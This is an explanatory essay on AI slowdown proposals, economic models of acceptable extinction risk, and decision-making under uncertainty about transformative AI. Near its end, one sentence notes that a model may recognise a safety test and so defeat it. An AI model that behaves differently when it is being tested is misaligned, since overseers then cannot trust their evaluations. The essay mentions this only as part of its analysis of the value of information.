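The assumption about computing power has drawn the most technical criticism. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a much more efficient learning method, after which restrictions on giant data centres would no longer help, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that the plan does slow research on algorithms, but that banning researchers from talking would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.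 Lukas Finnveden added that if officials from both countries monitored secret research, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and each could then use it in secret.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has a different objection, which he calls "dry tinder". The world keeps building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapses, the race restarts with far more computing power. By the project's own estimate, a year of progress could take about two months with ten times as much computing power.

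The plan addresses this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's chips, or the countries could build in third countries (the Americans in Mongolia, say, and the Chinese in Canada), where a rival could wreck the machines without killing anyone. Both sides would have to be sure that the switches will work and that nobody will use them too early, for instance during a false alarm. The opposite trade-off would be to let algorithms improve and limit the supply of chips, which one contributor to the project thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan restricts algorithms and lets the supply of chips grow because a secret project can steal an algorithm but can't easily steal a data centre.

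### Refusing to build, and what else to aim for

A halt to frontier development removes the immediate danger from more powerful AI, whether or not anyone can solve alignment. Under Plan S, the halt would last at least a few years. Versions of the plan set different conditions for ending it, such as progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, or people with enhanced intelligence. Kokotajlo considers Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

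Byrnes counts refusal as one of four hopes of people working on transformative AI. The other three assume that somebody builds it or that people themselves become much more capable.

| Vision | Work it calls for | Byrnes's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Helper AIs that do what their supervisors want | Interpretability, better oversight, tests of models, approval for large training runs | Somebody builds a ruthless autonomous AI that people and their helpers can't stop |
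| Autonomous AIs that do what they think is best | Giving AI good values, for example by copying the basis of human social instincts | People lose their influence within years, so everything depends on the AIs' values |
| Enhanced human brains | Gene therapy, embryo selection, links between brains and computers | They arrive too late, or can't keep up with AI |
| No transformative AI | Public campaigns, legislation, tracking chips | A permanent ban is neither feasible nor desirable |

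Some supporters of refusal want to wait until alignment is solved, while others never want to live in a world that AI has remade. The two groups can campaign together for a pause but would disagree about how to end it. Byrnes welcomes delay, all else being equal, and would be glad if transformative AI took 17 years instead of 11. But he says people would have to use the extra years to prepare one of the other visions, and he suspects that many popular proposals for delay would speed AI up.

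He thinks stopping for ever is unrealistic. With the right algorithm, human-level AI could probably run on a single consumer graphics card, so a permanent ban would require governments to stop all research on algorithms, including some neuroscience, or to send police from house to house to confiscate computers. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a ten-year halt, since for now the most powerful systems still need huge data centres.

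Supporters of a longer halt also need to say what people would do with the time. In the launch discussion, one reader suggested making humanity more intelligent and leaving the hard decisions to wiser successors. Kokotajlo thought a large rise in intelligence across the population was very unlikely even within 60 years. He also saw no guarantee that more intelligent people would be more careful, because they might build superintelligence faster.

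Byrnes expects autonomous AIs to arrive whether or not they are a good idea. He has mixed feelings about trying to create them, partly because most people don't want a new intelligent species, but he thinks somebody should prepare for them. So someone can campaign against building an AI and also research how to make it kinder, in case the campaign fails.

### Objections to slowing down

Many opponents of a slowdown fear that if the United States slows alone, China will overtake it, and Chinese developers may be no more careful. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so a slower America also means a slower China. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States works at half speed for a year. China will have caught up by the end of the year if its progress is independent, but will still be behind if it can only follow. The truth is probably between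 the two, so a short American slowdown is fairly safe, but a long one is risky without a deal. With inspections, the main worry would be cheating rather than open competition, and a cheat would have only a small share of the world's chips.

Another objection is that a slowdown gives dangerous power to whoever enforces it. Governments would decide who may train advanced AI and would inspect the people who do. In Plan A, they also restrict the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones under international monitoring. Around 2040, once people are very sure AI is aligned, they give it control of nuclear weapons so that no leader can use them in a coup. If people were wrong about alignment, this would be disastrous.

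*Plan A* argues that a race would concentrate power more than a slowdown would. The winner of a race might control the world's only superintelligences for some months, with nobody able to object. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, with no single world regulator, and many companies catch up with the leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to critics in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that large problems often require burdensome measures but refuses to equate these with authoritarianism. How much surveillance a slowdown needs depends on the hardware that dangerous AI requires. Inspecting a few hundred enormous data centers doesn't require spying on ordinary people, but Hodak's fear of a surveillance state becomes realistic if dangerous AI can run on a home computer. A slowdown therefore threatens freedom least in its early years, while dangerous AI still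 needs large data centers.

Delay also means that people will die of diseases that AI could have cured. Alexander replies that the slow path would still be astonishingly fast. He expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under Plan A, whereas an optimist hopes for one by 2050. Kokotajlo adds that even if AI never improved beyond its present abilities, its spread over 20 years would change society about as much as the internet did. This is a good defense of Plan A, which pauses only after AI has reached the level of top experts. Plan S would stop AI before then, so its supporters have to accept the lost cures and argue that the lower risk of extinction is worth more.

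Some critics think no government will do any of this. Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo expects any success to be messy and improvised, and compares it with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. That alliance formed only after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. The two governments may not see AI as a common threat until it has caused comparable harm, and by then a slowdown could be too late.

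## How much risk of catastrophe faster growth could justify

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both have to decide how much risk of extinction AI's benefits are worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies this question with a small mathematical model. Depending on the assumptions, the best choice ranges from never using the AI to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones built the model to find out what the answer depends on, and doesn't claim to know which answer is right. The model covers the grid's two transformative quadrants, because it assumes that AI speeds up growth and leaves open how dangerous it is.

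### The stopping rule

While society uses the AI, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* a year, and humanity has a chance *δ* of going extinct each year. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use the AI and then switches it off. To keep things simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone consumes the same amount, *c*, for ever after. With c₀ for consumption today,

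c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT).

Let u(c) be the *utility*, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. Society maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c).

The size of the population and the discount rate on future wellbeing don't matter here, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. Running the AI slightly longer changes expected utility at the rate

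e^(−δT) × [g × c × u′(c) − δ × u(c)],

where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. In the brackets, the gain from more growth comes first, and then the expected loss from extinction. Society should stop when the two are equal, which means

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

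Jones sets the growth rate, *g*, at 10%, which is five times normal American growth but short of the tenfold test for transformative AI. He tries 1% and 2% for the annual risk of catastrophe, *δ*, figures he admits he made up. At 1%, *g* ÷ *δ* is 10, so society should use the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. At 2%, the ratio is 5, and a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption, so society should never start. Society should start only if the risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year.

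### Why the curvature of utility matters

How long society should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a *coefficient of risk aversion*, γ. When γ is higher, the value falls faster and the utility function is more sharply curved.

If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With today's consumption set to 1, utility u(c) and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln c. That value reaches 10 when ln c is 4. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times as rich. The total risk of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

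If γ is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer (c = 11/7). Reaching that point takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4.4%, which Jones rounds to 4%.

The results differ because utility has a ceiling in the second case. Today's utility is 6 and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough growth can compensate for almost any risk. The table also includes a lower annual risk, calculated with the same formulas.

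| Annual risk | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5.3% total risk |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4.4% total risk |
| 2% | Never start | Never start |

Lowering the AI's annual risk of catastrophe increases the total risk that society should accept, because the AI becomes worth using for much longer. With logarithmic utility, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the acceptable total risk from a third to a half.

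Overestimating the value of wealth is also worse than underestimating it. If γ is really 2 and society follows the 40-year plan, expected utility falls from 6 to 4.7. If utility is really logarithmic and society stops after 4.5 years, expected utility still rises to 6.2, though it could have reached 6.7.

Another reason Jones finds the logarithmic case unappealing is that it would make any risk short of certain extinction acceptable if AI could deliver infinite consumption at once. Many economists use values of γ above 1, which put a ceiling on the value of consumption. But *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that develops Jones's model, mentions the objection that this ceiling may not be fixed, since people keep inventing things that no money could buy before. If new medicines and products keep raising the ceiling, growth is worth more than the second case allows, and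 society should accept more risk.

### If AI also lengthens lives

In a fuller version of the model, Jones compares using AI with never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, humanity faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
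|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth. Extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and they offset the risk of death directly. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. With a 1% yearly chance of dying as well, a person's future is worth 50 years of life today. Halving the chance of dying raises its worth to about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%. Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from similar reasoning, but with much longer lives and no discounting.

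The model behind these limits assumes that mortality never improves without the risky AI. If ordinary medicine or narrow tools like AlphaFold could deliver some of the same cures, the risky AI would add fewer years of life and the acceptable risk would fall.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

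His main example has a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that part. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. None of these results count future generations. Giving them modest weight raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

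Spending of 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high given the value Jones himself places on a life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per American, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include the cost of only one of the ten years, and the simulations have the same problem.

His simpler estimate is more reliable. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth up to $10,000 per person a year for ten years, or about 12% of GDP. If safety work could remove a tenth of that risk, it would justify spending up to 1.2% of GDP a year. The justified amount depends heavily on how much risk a given sum would remove, and nobody has good evidence on that.

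Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on prevention. They think an argument based on the enormous number of future people is unsuitable for democratic governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices today.

### If the risk changes or growth continues anyway

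Jones's stopping rule treats the annual risk, *δ*, as fixed, but safety research could lower it before anyone uses the AI. At an annual risk of 2%, society should never start using it. If several years of research could bring the risk down to 1%, it would be best to wait and then use the AI, for 40 years if utility is logarithmic. The chance to lower the risk therefore favours starting later but also using the AI for longer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

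The forum post tests a six-month pause when AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. In most of its cases, a pause that cut the annual risk by 5% or 10% (to 0.95% or 0.9%) did slightly more harm than good because it delayed the growth. The pause helped only when γ was low and either the future counted heavily or the risk fell by 10%. The largest gain was 3.27% of the future's value, while typical losses were around 0.4%. The post also tried to find the best length of pause, but its author reported in August 2025 that the calculation contained an error and that, with the code corrected, pausing is better for some settings.

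The risk could also rise as AI makes the world richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, includes models in which the risk increases with consumption. If the risk rises over time, society should stop earlier. For example, if the annual risk in the logarithmic case rose steadily from 1% to 2% over 40 years, society should stop after 14 years, with a total risk of 15%.

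Jones's stopping rule also assumes no growth without AI, which makes switching AI off look worse than it is. The forum post instead assumes 2% growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. When utility is almost logarithmic, these changes shorten the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

### If stopping isn't safe

In Jones's model, switching the AI off ends all danger. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that some dangers last as long as a technology exists. Suppose engineered pathogens carry a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until better defences arrive after 50 years of research. The total risk is then about 10%. Doubling the speed of research shortens the dangerous period to 25 years and cuts the risk to about 5%. If research stops, the danger never ends, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Growth can also reduce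 the danger by making societies richer and so more willing to spend on safety. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

If AI would hasten the end of a danger like this, society should accept more risk from AI. But this argument is weaker when the danger is misaligned AI, because much of that danger comes from creating more powerful systems. In Jones's model, faster growth doesn't change the total risk of reaching a given level of wealth, so people can reduce their risk only by stopping earlier. Doubling both growth and annual risk gets people to the same wealth in half the time, with the same chance of extinction.

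Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress could raise or lower risk when the danger comes from developing a technology. Their case for speed applies when all technologies advance faster and governments respond sensibly to risk. They agree that targeted choices, such as slowing the most dangerous AI while vaccines and software defences continue to improve, may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

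### If future generations count for more

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Suppose γ is 2 and AI would bring infinite consumption. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

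The 91% figure depends on the model's population assumptions. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If the same number of people were born each year and nobody discounted the future, doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of at most 50%.

Both figures also depend on the assumption that AI must come now or never, which leaves out Bostrom's point that a long delay can be best for future generations if it makes AI safer. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

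### If nobody decides for everyone

Jones assumes that one planner chooses for humanity, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". Carl Shulman similarly objects to treating policy on existential risk as a single decision for the whole world, a criticism repeated in a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

Rivalry leads to more risk than the planner would accept. If four countries can each gain 10% growth by using AI, and each adds 0.5 percentage points to everyone's annual risk, the total risk is 2%, and under Jones's rule all four should stop. But a country that stops gives up its 10% growth and removes only its own 0.5 points of risk. That is a ratio of growth to risk of 20, far above the value of a year of life, so all four carry on, although they would all be better off with an agreement to stop.

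People with different incomes would also choose differently. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. With 10% growth and a 2% annual risk, the poorer person would want to start using the AI and the richer one wouldn't. This assumes the poorer person's income grows as fast as everyone else's. Someone who expected no share of the gains would have no reason to take any risk. A company's owners might receive far more than an average share, so they could have reason to take too much risk.

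*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of catastrophe of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. When many people decide for themselves whether to launch a system, a safer method could persuade some of them to launch one they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Spreading safety techniques may therefore sometimes increase the total risk, unless rules also limit who may launch such systems.

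## Choosing what to do when the quadrant is unknown

Jones's model assumes that AI will speed up growth, so it can't help someone who doubts that AI will be transformative. Most people choosing a policy, a research topic or a charity are unsure both how transformative and how dangerous AI will be. They need a way to compare options that do well in different quadrants.

This table uses invented probabilities and payoffs to show how such comparisons work. Each payoff is the improvement over doing nothing, in arbitrary points. For limited AI, "dangerous" means a substantial risk of an event that kills over a million people or does over $100 billion of damage. For transformative AI, it means a substantial risk of existential catastrophe.

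| Invented payoffs | Limited and safe (35%) | Limited and dangerous (25%) | Transformative and safe (20%) | Transformative and dangerous (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Alignment research | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| A pause | −3 | −1 | −8 | 15 |
| Faster deployment | 2 | −2 | 8 | −15 |

No option is best in every quadrant. A pause does the most good in the worst quadrant and a lot of harm in the transformative and safe one, while faster deployment does the reverse. Alignment research is not the best choice in any quadrant, but it does no harm in any of them.

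### Four rules for choosing

The *expected value* of an option is its average payoff, weighted by the probability of each quadrant. For alignment research it is

0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.65.

This is the highest of the four, just ahead of resilience at 2.3. The rule uses all the information in the table, but its result is only as reliable as the probabilities.

Another rule is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst payoff is least bad. This eliminates a pause (−8) and faster deployment (−15), but resilience and alignment research tie at 0. Doing nothing also scores 0 in every case, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either of them to doing nothing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers economists' models of climate policy, describes the choices this rule produces as often too conservative.

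*Regret* is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same quadrant. If AI turns out to be transformative and safe, someone who chose resilience gets 1 point when faster deployment would have brought 8, a regret of 7. The regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is alignment research, with a largest regret of 6. Economists have applied this rule to climate policy, where they disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. Its weakness is that it ignores how likely each quadrant is, so it would make the same choice even if the transformative and dangerous quadrant had a probability of one in a million.

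A fourth rule is to set a standard for "good enough" and pick the option that meets it in the most quadrants. If the standard is 3 points, that option is resilience.

| | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Quadrants with at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 2.3 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Alignment research | 2.65 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| A pause | 0.1 | −8 | 16 | 1 |
| Faster deployment | −1.2 | −15 | 30 | 1 |

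The result depends heavily on the standard chosen. With a standard of 1 point, alignment research ties with resilience. If "good enough" meant the best option available, faster deployment would win because it comes first in both safe quadrants, even though it has the lowest expected value and the largest regret.

### How far the answer depends on one probability

The probability of the transformative and dangerous quadrant is probably the most disputed number in the table. If it varies while the other three probabilities stay in the same proportion to each other, the option with the highest expected value changes three times.

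| Probability of the transformative and dangerous quadrant | Best option by expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7% | Faster deployment |
| 0.7% to 16% | Resilience |
| 16% to 47% | Alignment research |
| Above 47% | A pause |

People who agree on every payoff could therefore support four different policies. Huang, whose estimate is 0%, would choose faster deployment, and Kokotajlo, whose estimate is more than half, would choose a pause. Most of the people between them don't need a precise probability, since anyone with an estimate from 16% to 47% would choose the same policy.

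The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If some companies evaded the pause and its payoff in the worst quadrant fell from 15 to 12, a pause would be better than alignment research only above about 69%. Doubts about whether governments can enforce a pause can therefore matter as much as doubts about the danger.

### What it is worth to know the quadrant

Someone who knew the quadrant in advance could always pick the best option in it. On average this would bring

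0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.20 × 15 = 6.8 points,

which is 4.15 more than alignment research brings without that knowledge. This difference is the *value of information*. It is larger than the expected value of any of the four options, and it sets an upper limit on what forecasting and safety testing could be worth here.

Learning the answer to only one of the grid's two questions is worth less than learning both. Knowing whether AI will be transformative would add 1.25 points, because people would choose resilience if its effects were limited and alignment research if it were transformative. Knowing whether AI will be dangerous would add 2.4 points, because they could choose faster deployment if it were safe and a pause if it were dangerous.

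Imperfect information is worth much less than this suggests. A test for danger that was right 80% of the time would add only 0.37 points. Even after a "dangerous" result, a pause would have a lower expected value than alignment research, because the risk of a false alarm would be too high. A test may well be less than 80% accurate if the model can recognise it.

Forecasts can be more useful if they are tied to decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials learn little from a 20% forecast if they don't know whether their actions would change the odds. They suggest asking conditional questions instead, such as how AI would develop under different investment or diplomatic policies. For the table, this would mean collecting evidence about the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

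### Robust decision making

Under *deep uncertainty*, people can't agree on the probabilities, or have no good basis for assigning any. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for this situation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of describing a single best-estimate future from models and data. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. People who distrust a forecast can dismiss the policy built on it, even when that policy would also work if the forecast were wrong.

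The method starts with a plan, which may come from any side of the debate. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, then look for what the failures have in common. For example, a city's water plan might fail mainly when demand grows quickly during a drought. The planners revise the plan to handle that combination and test it again. The revised plan usually includes actions to take now, *signposts* to watch for, and actions to take if a signpost appears.

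An early RAND study of climate policy shows how this works. It tested whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technologies get cheaper and how much damage warming does. The researchers generated 1,611 futures that all matched the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. A tax alone did best if new technologies spread easily and warming did little damage, and a tax combined with a subsidy did best otherwise. The combination lost little when it was the wrong choice, whereas the tax alone often lost a lot. A computer search for plausible futures that would contradict the researchers' conclusion found none.

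They didn't have to agree on how likely each future was, but someone still had to judge which inputs to vary and by how much. As with Mengesha and colleagues' library of crises, the mix of futures also affects the result, because each future in effect counts equally. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the philosophical case for choosing plans that are good enough across many futures. They use decision theory and voting theory to work out which version of this rule is easiest to defend.

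The same procedure can improve on the options in the invented table. Alignment research has a regret of 5 in the limited and dangerous quadrant, where resilience does far better. One revision is to split the money equally between the two. If half the money buys 70% of each option's benefit, because the best projects are funded first, the combination scores 0, 4.9, 2.1 and 9.1. Its regret in the limited and dangerous quadrant is 1.1 instead of 5, and its expected value is about 3.5, higher than that of either option alone. Its remaining weak point is the transformative row, where its regret is 5.9 in both quadrants.

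A signpost could reduce that regret. People could start with the combination and agree in advance to support a pause if evidence pushed the probability of the worst quadrant high enough. This only works if they do the slow preparation for a pause beforehand, such as working out how to inspect data centres.

### Attempts to apply this to AI

Robust decision making has had little direct use in AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a June 2026 proposal to introduce it, says its author knew of nobody using it there. It proposes open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios and that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans.

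The proposal uses a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips that AI needs, to show why a handful of scenarios may be too few. China might block exports of chips, block imports of the materials for making them, or invade. The factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left idle. The United States might or might not have taken each of three measures: building factories at home, stockpiling chips and offering visas to Taiwanese engineers. That makes 3 × 4 × 2³ = 96 combinations, not counting what other countries do.

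A computer can run through these quickly, but only if somebody can write down how each one affects AI. Water supply planners have decades of records to check their models against. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so thousands of runs could all repeat the same mistaken assumption. The proposal mentions a related danger, which is that if many think tanks adapted the same model, they would tend to share its blind spots and fail together. Signposts may also be hard to see in AI, because companies and governments have reasons to keep their progress secret until it is too late to prepare.

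Existing work on AI uses simpler versions of the idea. GO-Science intends its five scenarios for 2030 as a shared starting point for British officials. Each team is supposed to consider a policy in each scenario, asking what that world would mean for its area and how the policy would have to change. GO-Science also suggests using the scenarios to plan for shocks and look for early warnings.

For example, a team might plan to retrain office workers whom AI has displaced. The plan could work well in Slow Burn, where job losses are concentrated in certain sectors. In Transformation Economy, AI does most tasks without people, so many of the jobs the workers were training for might disappear before the courses ended. The team could then add income support that starts automatically if unemployment among recent trainees passes a certain level. Without probabilities for the scenarios, the team can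 find this weakness but can't determine how much to spend on fixing it. The real future could also begin as one scenario and turn into another.

The choice of scenarios affects the results of such tests. CFG, a European think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research three times as fast. The researchers discarded the implausible and less relevant of the 512 possible combinations of answers and grouped the rest. They left out futures in which powerful open models don't lead to large-scale misuse. They didn't consider these unlikely, but they thought scenarios with misuse were more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. CFG's *The future of AI* recommends using the five published scenarios to find policies that work well across a range of futures. But a ban on open models would look better in this test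 than it should, because the test leaves out the futures in which the ban would do the most unnecessary harm.

Another approach is to study one future in detail, as *AI 2040* does for Plan A. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals this way. The story might reveal, for instance, that a new agency would need inspectors two years before anyone could train them. A detailed story is good for finding missing steps like this, but it can't show whether the plan would work if events went differently.

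Planners can also test people in simulated crises. Girven says his team at RAND has run 52 two-hour exercises, based on nine imaginary AGI crises, for officials, researchers and company leaders. The team wants to learn which decisions and abilities a real crisis would require, and doesn't treat the imaginary ones as predictions.

### When to change the plan

Planners who use signposts need some agreement about what to watch. If AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research, Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking any plan that assumes AGI is far off. Judging by METR's tests, the software signpost may be close, but AI does much worse in real work, so planners would have to decide in advance which kind of evidence counts.

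Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that its designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This worry is reasonable, but officials who promise only to "reassess" can keep doing so while the danger grows. One compromise is to make a meeting or an inspection automatic and leave larger steps to judgement.

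The right signpost also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in a laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Governments can wait to help displaced workers until job losses appear in the statistics, but they need to set up the benefit system years earlier.

### Communities spread out and individuals specialise

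The combination of resilience and alignment research does better than either alone only because of diminishing returns. If the second half of the money achieved as much as the first half, the combination would have an expected value of 2.475, which is less than alignment research alone. A large community usually faces diminishing returns because it runs out of good projects and qualified people. Dickens advises individuals to specialise because they usually don't face this problem.

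The best choice for an individual therefore depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose the benefit from each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, and the best division is about 57% on alignment research and 43% on resilience. If 90% of people already work on alignment, one more person does about 2.6 times as much good by working on resilience, even though alignment research has the higher expected value overall. Skills also matter, since a good epidemiologist may be a poor alignment researcher.

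A community with varied plans also has some protection against surprise. The proposal for AI modelling software concedes that think tanks with different plans might manage without such software, because a few of them would probably be ready for any given shock and could cover for the others while they recovered. Sarma and colleagues similarly think it matters less whether each investor hedges than whether investors as a whole are prepared for both early and late AGI.

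However, some options don't combine well. Two groups can work on vaccines and alignment without interfering with each other, but a campaign for a pause and a campaign for faster deployment largely cancel each other out. A country also can't pause half of its most dangerous project the way it can fund half of a research programme. A portfolio approach therefore works better for dividing research money than for choosing a national policy on whether to build superintelligence.

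### Futures in which effort has more effect

Someone might reasonably prepare for an unlikely future if their work would achieve much more there than in a likelier one. In the invented table, the transformative and dangerous quadrant has only a 20% probability but provides 2 of the 2.65 points for alignment research. The payoffs already include how much the work achieves in each quadrant, so adding weight for "leverage" would count that twice.

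The same question applies to timing. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance of arriving later. Work aimed at the early case is then better only if it would achieve more than four times as much in that case as other work would achieve in the late case.

There are good arguments for focusing on either an early or a late arrival of AI. If AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared, so each person who has may have more influence. Some opportunities also disappear early, such as Forethought's proposed deal to share AI's benefits. And if AI doesn't arrive within five years, people will still have time to prepare for a later arrival.

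But a longer wait gives work more time to build up. A researcher who trains ten students may achieve far more over 20 years than over two, and slow projects have to begin now to be ready even for a late arrival. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't mature in time if AGI arrived within a few years. Those preparations would have almost no leverage in that case, however important it is. The most useful work for an early arrival is work people can finish quickly, such as improving security at an AI company.

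Many people favour preparing for an early arrival because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, since a catastrophe is always worse than one more precaution. They don't accept it as a general rule for AI policy, but they do accept it for security against dangerous capabilities, where they would plan for the earlier of the plausible dates.

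### The case against looking for robustness

*On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals*, a 2026 essay on AI and animal welfare, argues that looking for robust interventions can do harm. Its author says that if they wanted their work to be robust and then discovered a future in which it would make things worse, they would feel "immense pressure to make up a story" about why it still helps.

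A small change to one payoff in the invented table can erase alignment research's lead over resilience. Alignment research gets 0 in the limited and safe quadrant. If it got −1 instead, because talented people could have done something more useful, its expected value would fall from 2.65 to 2.3, the same as resilience. An alignment researcher has an obvious motive to overlook that loss, and nobody could easily prove them wrong.

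The essay recommends stating the assumptions that make an intervention worthwhile. For example, someone who teaches AI models to consider animals could say that the work matters only if developers still control their models' values when AI becomes transformative. Others can then look for evidence against this assumption and compare the work with other options. Some assumptions are still hard to test, such as that AI won't kill everyone.

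The essay also recommends concentrating on plausible futures that give clear guidance, rather than dividing effort among all futures in proportion to their probability. One of its examples is a future in which AI nearly wipes out humanity. The best idea it mentions for helping animals in that future is to leave the survivors instructions for producing food without farming animals. If that is the best anyone can do, the author thinks advocates should ignore this future and work on those where they have more influence.

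The criticism is convincing against people who call their work robust without testing it, but much less so against robust decision making. In that method, analysts look for futures in which a plan fails, as the RAND researchers did when they searched for exceptions to their conclusion about carbon taxes. They also have to state their assumptions to put them into a model. Sarma and colleagues similarly ask decision-makers to separate policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on a particular date, and to say openly which is which. An honest search for robustness therefore produces the testable claims that the essay calls for.

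The essay's deeper objection is that robustness is impossible, because possible futures differ too much and people understand them too poorly. This is probably true if a robust action must be certain to do no harm in any future. But the same ignorance makes it hard to know whether a bet on one future will succeed. A bet can also fail completely if that future doesn't arrive, which matters most when a whole community has made the same bet.

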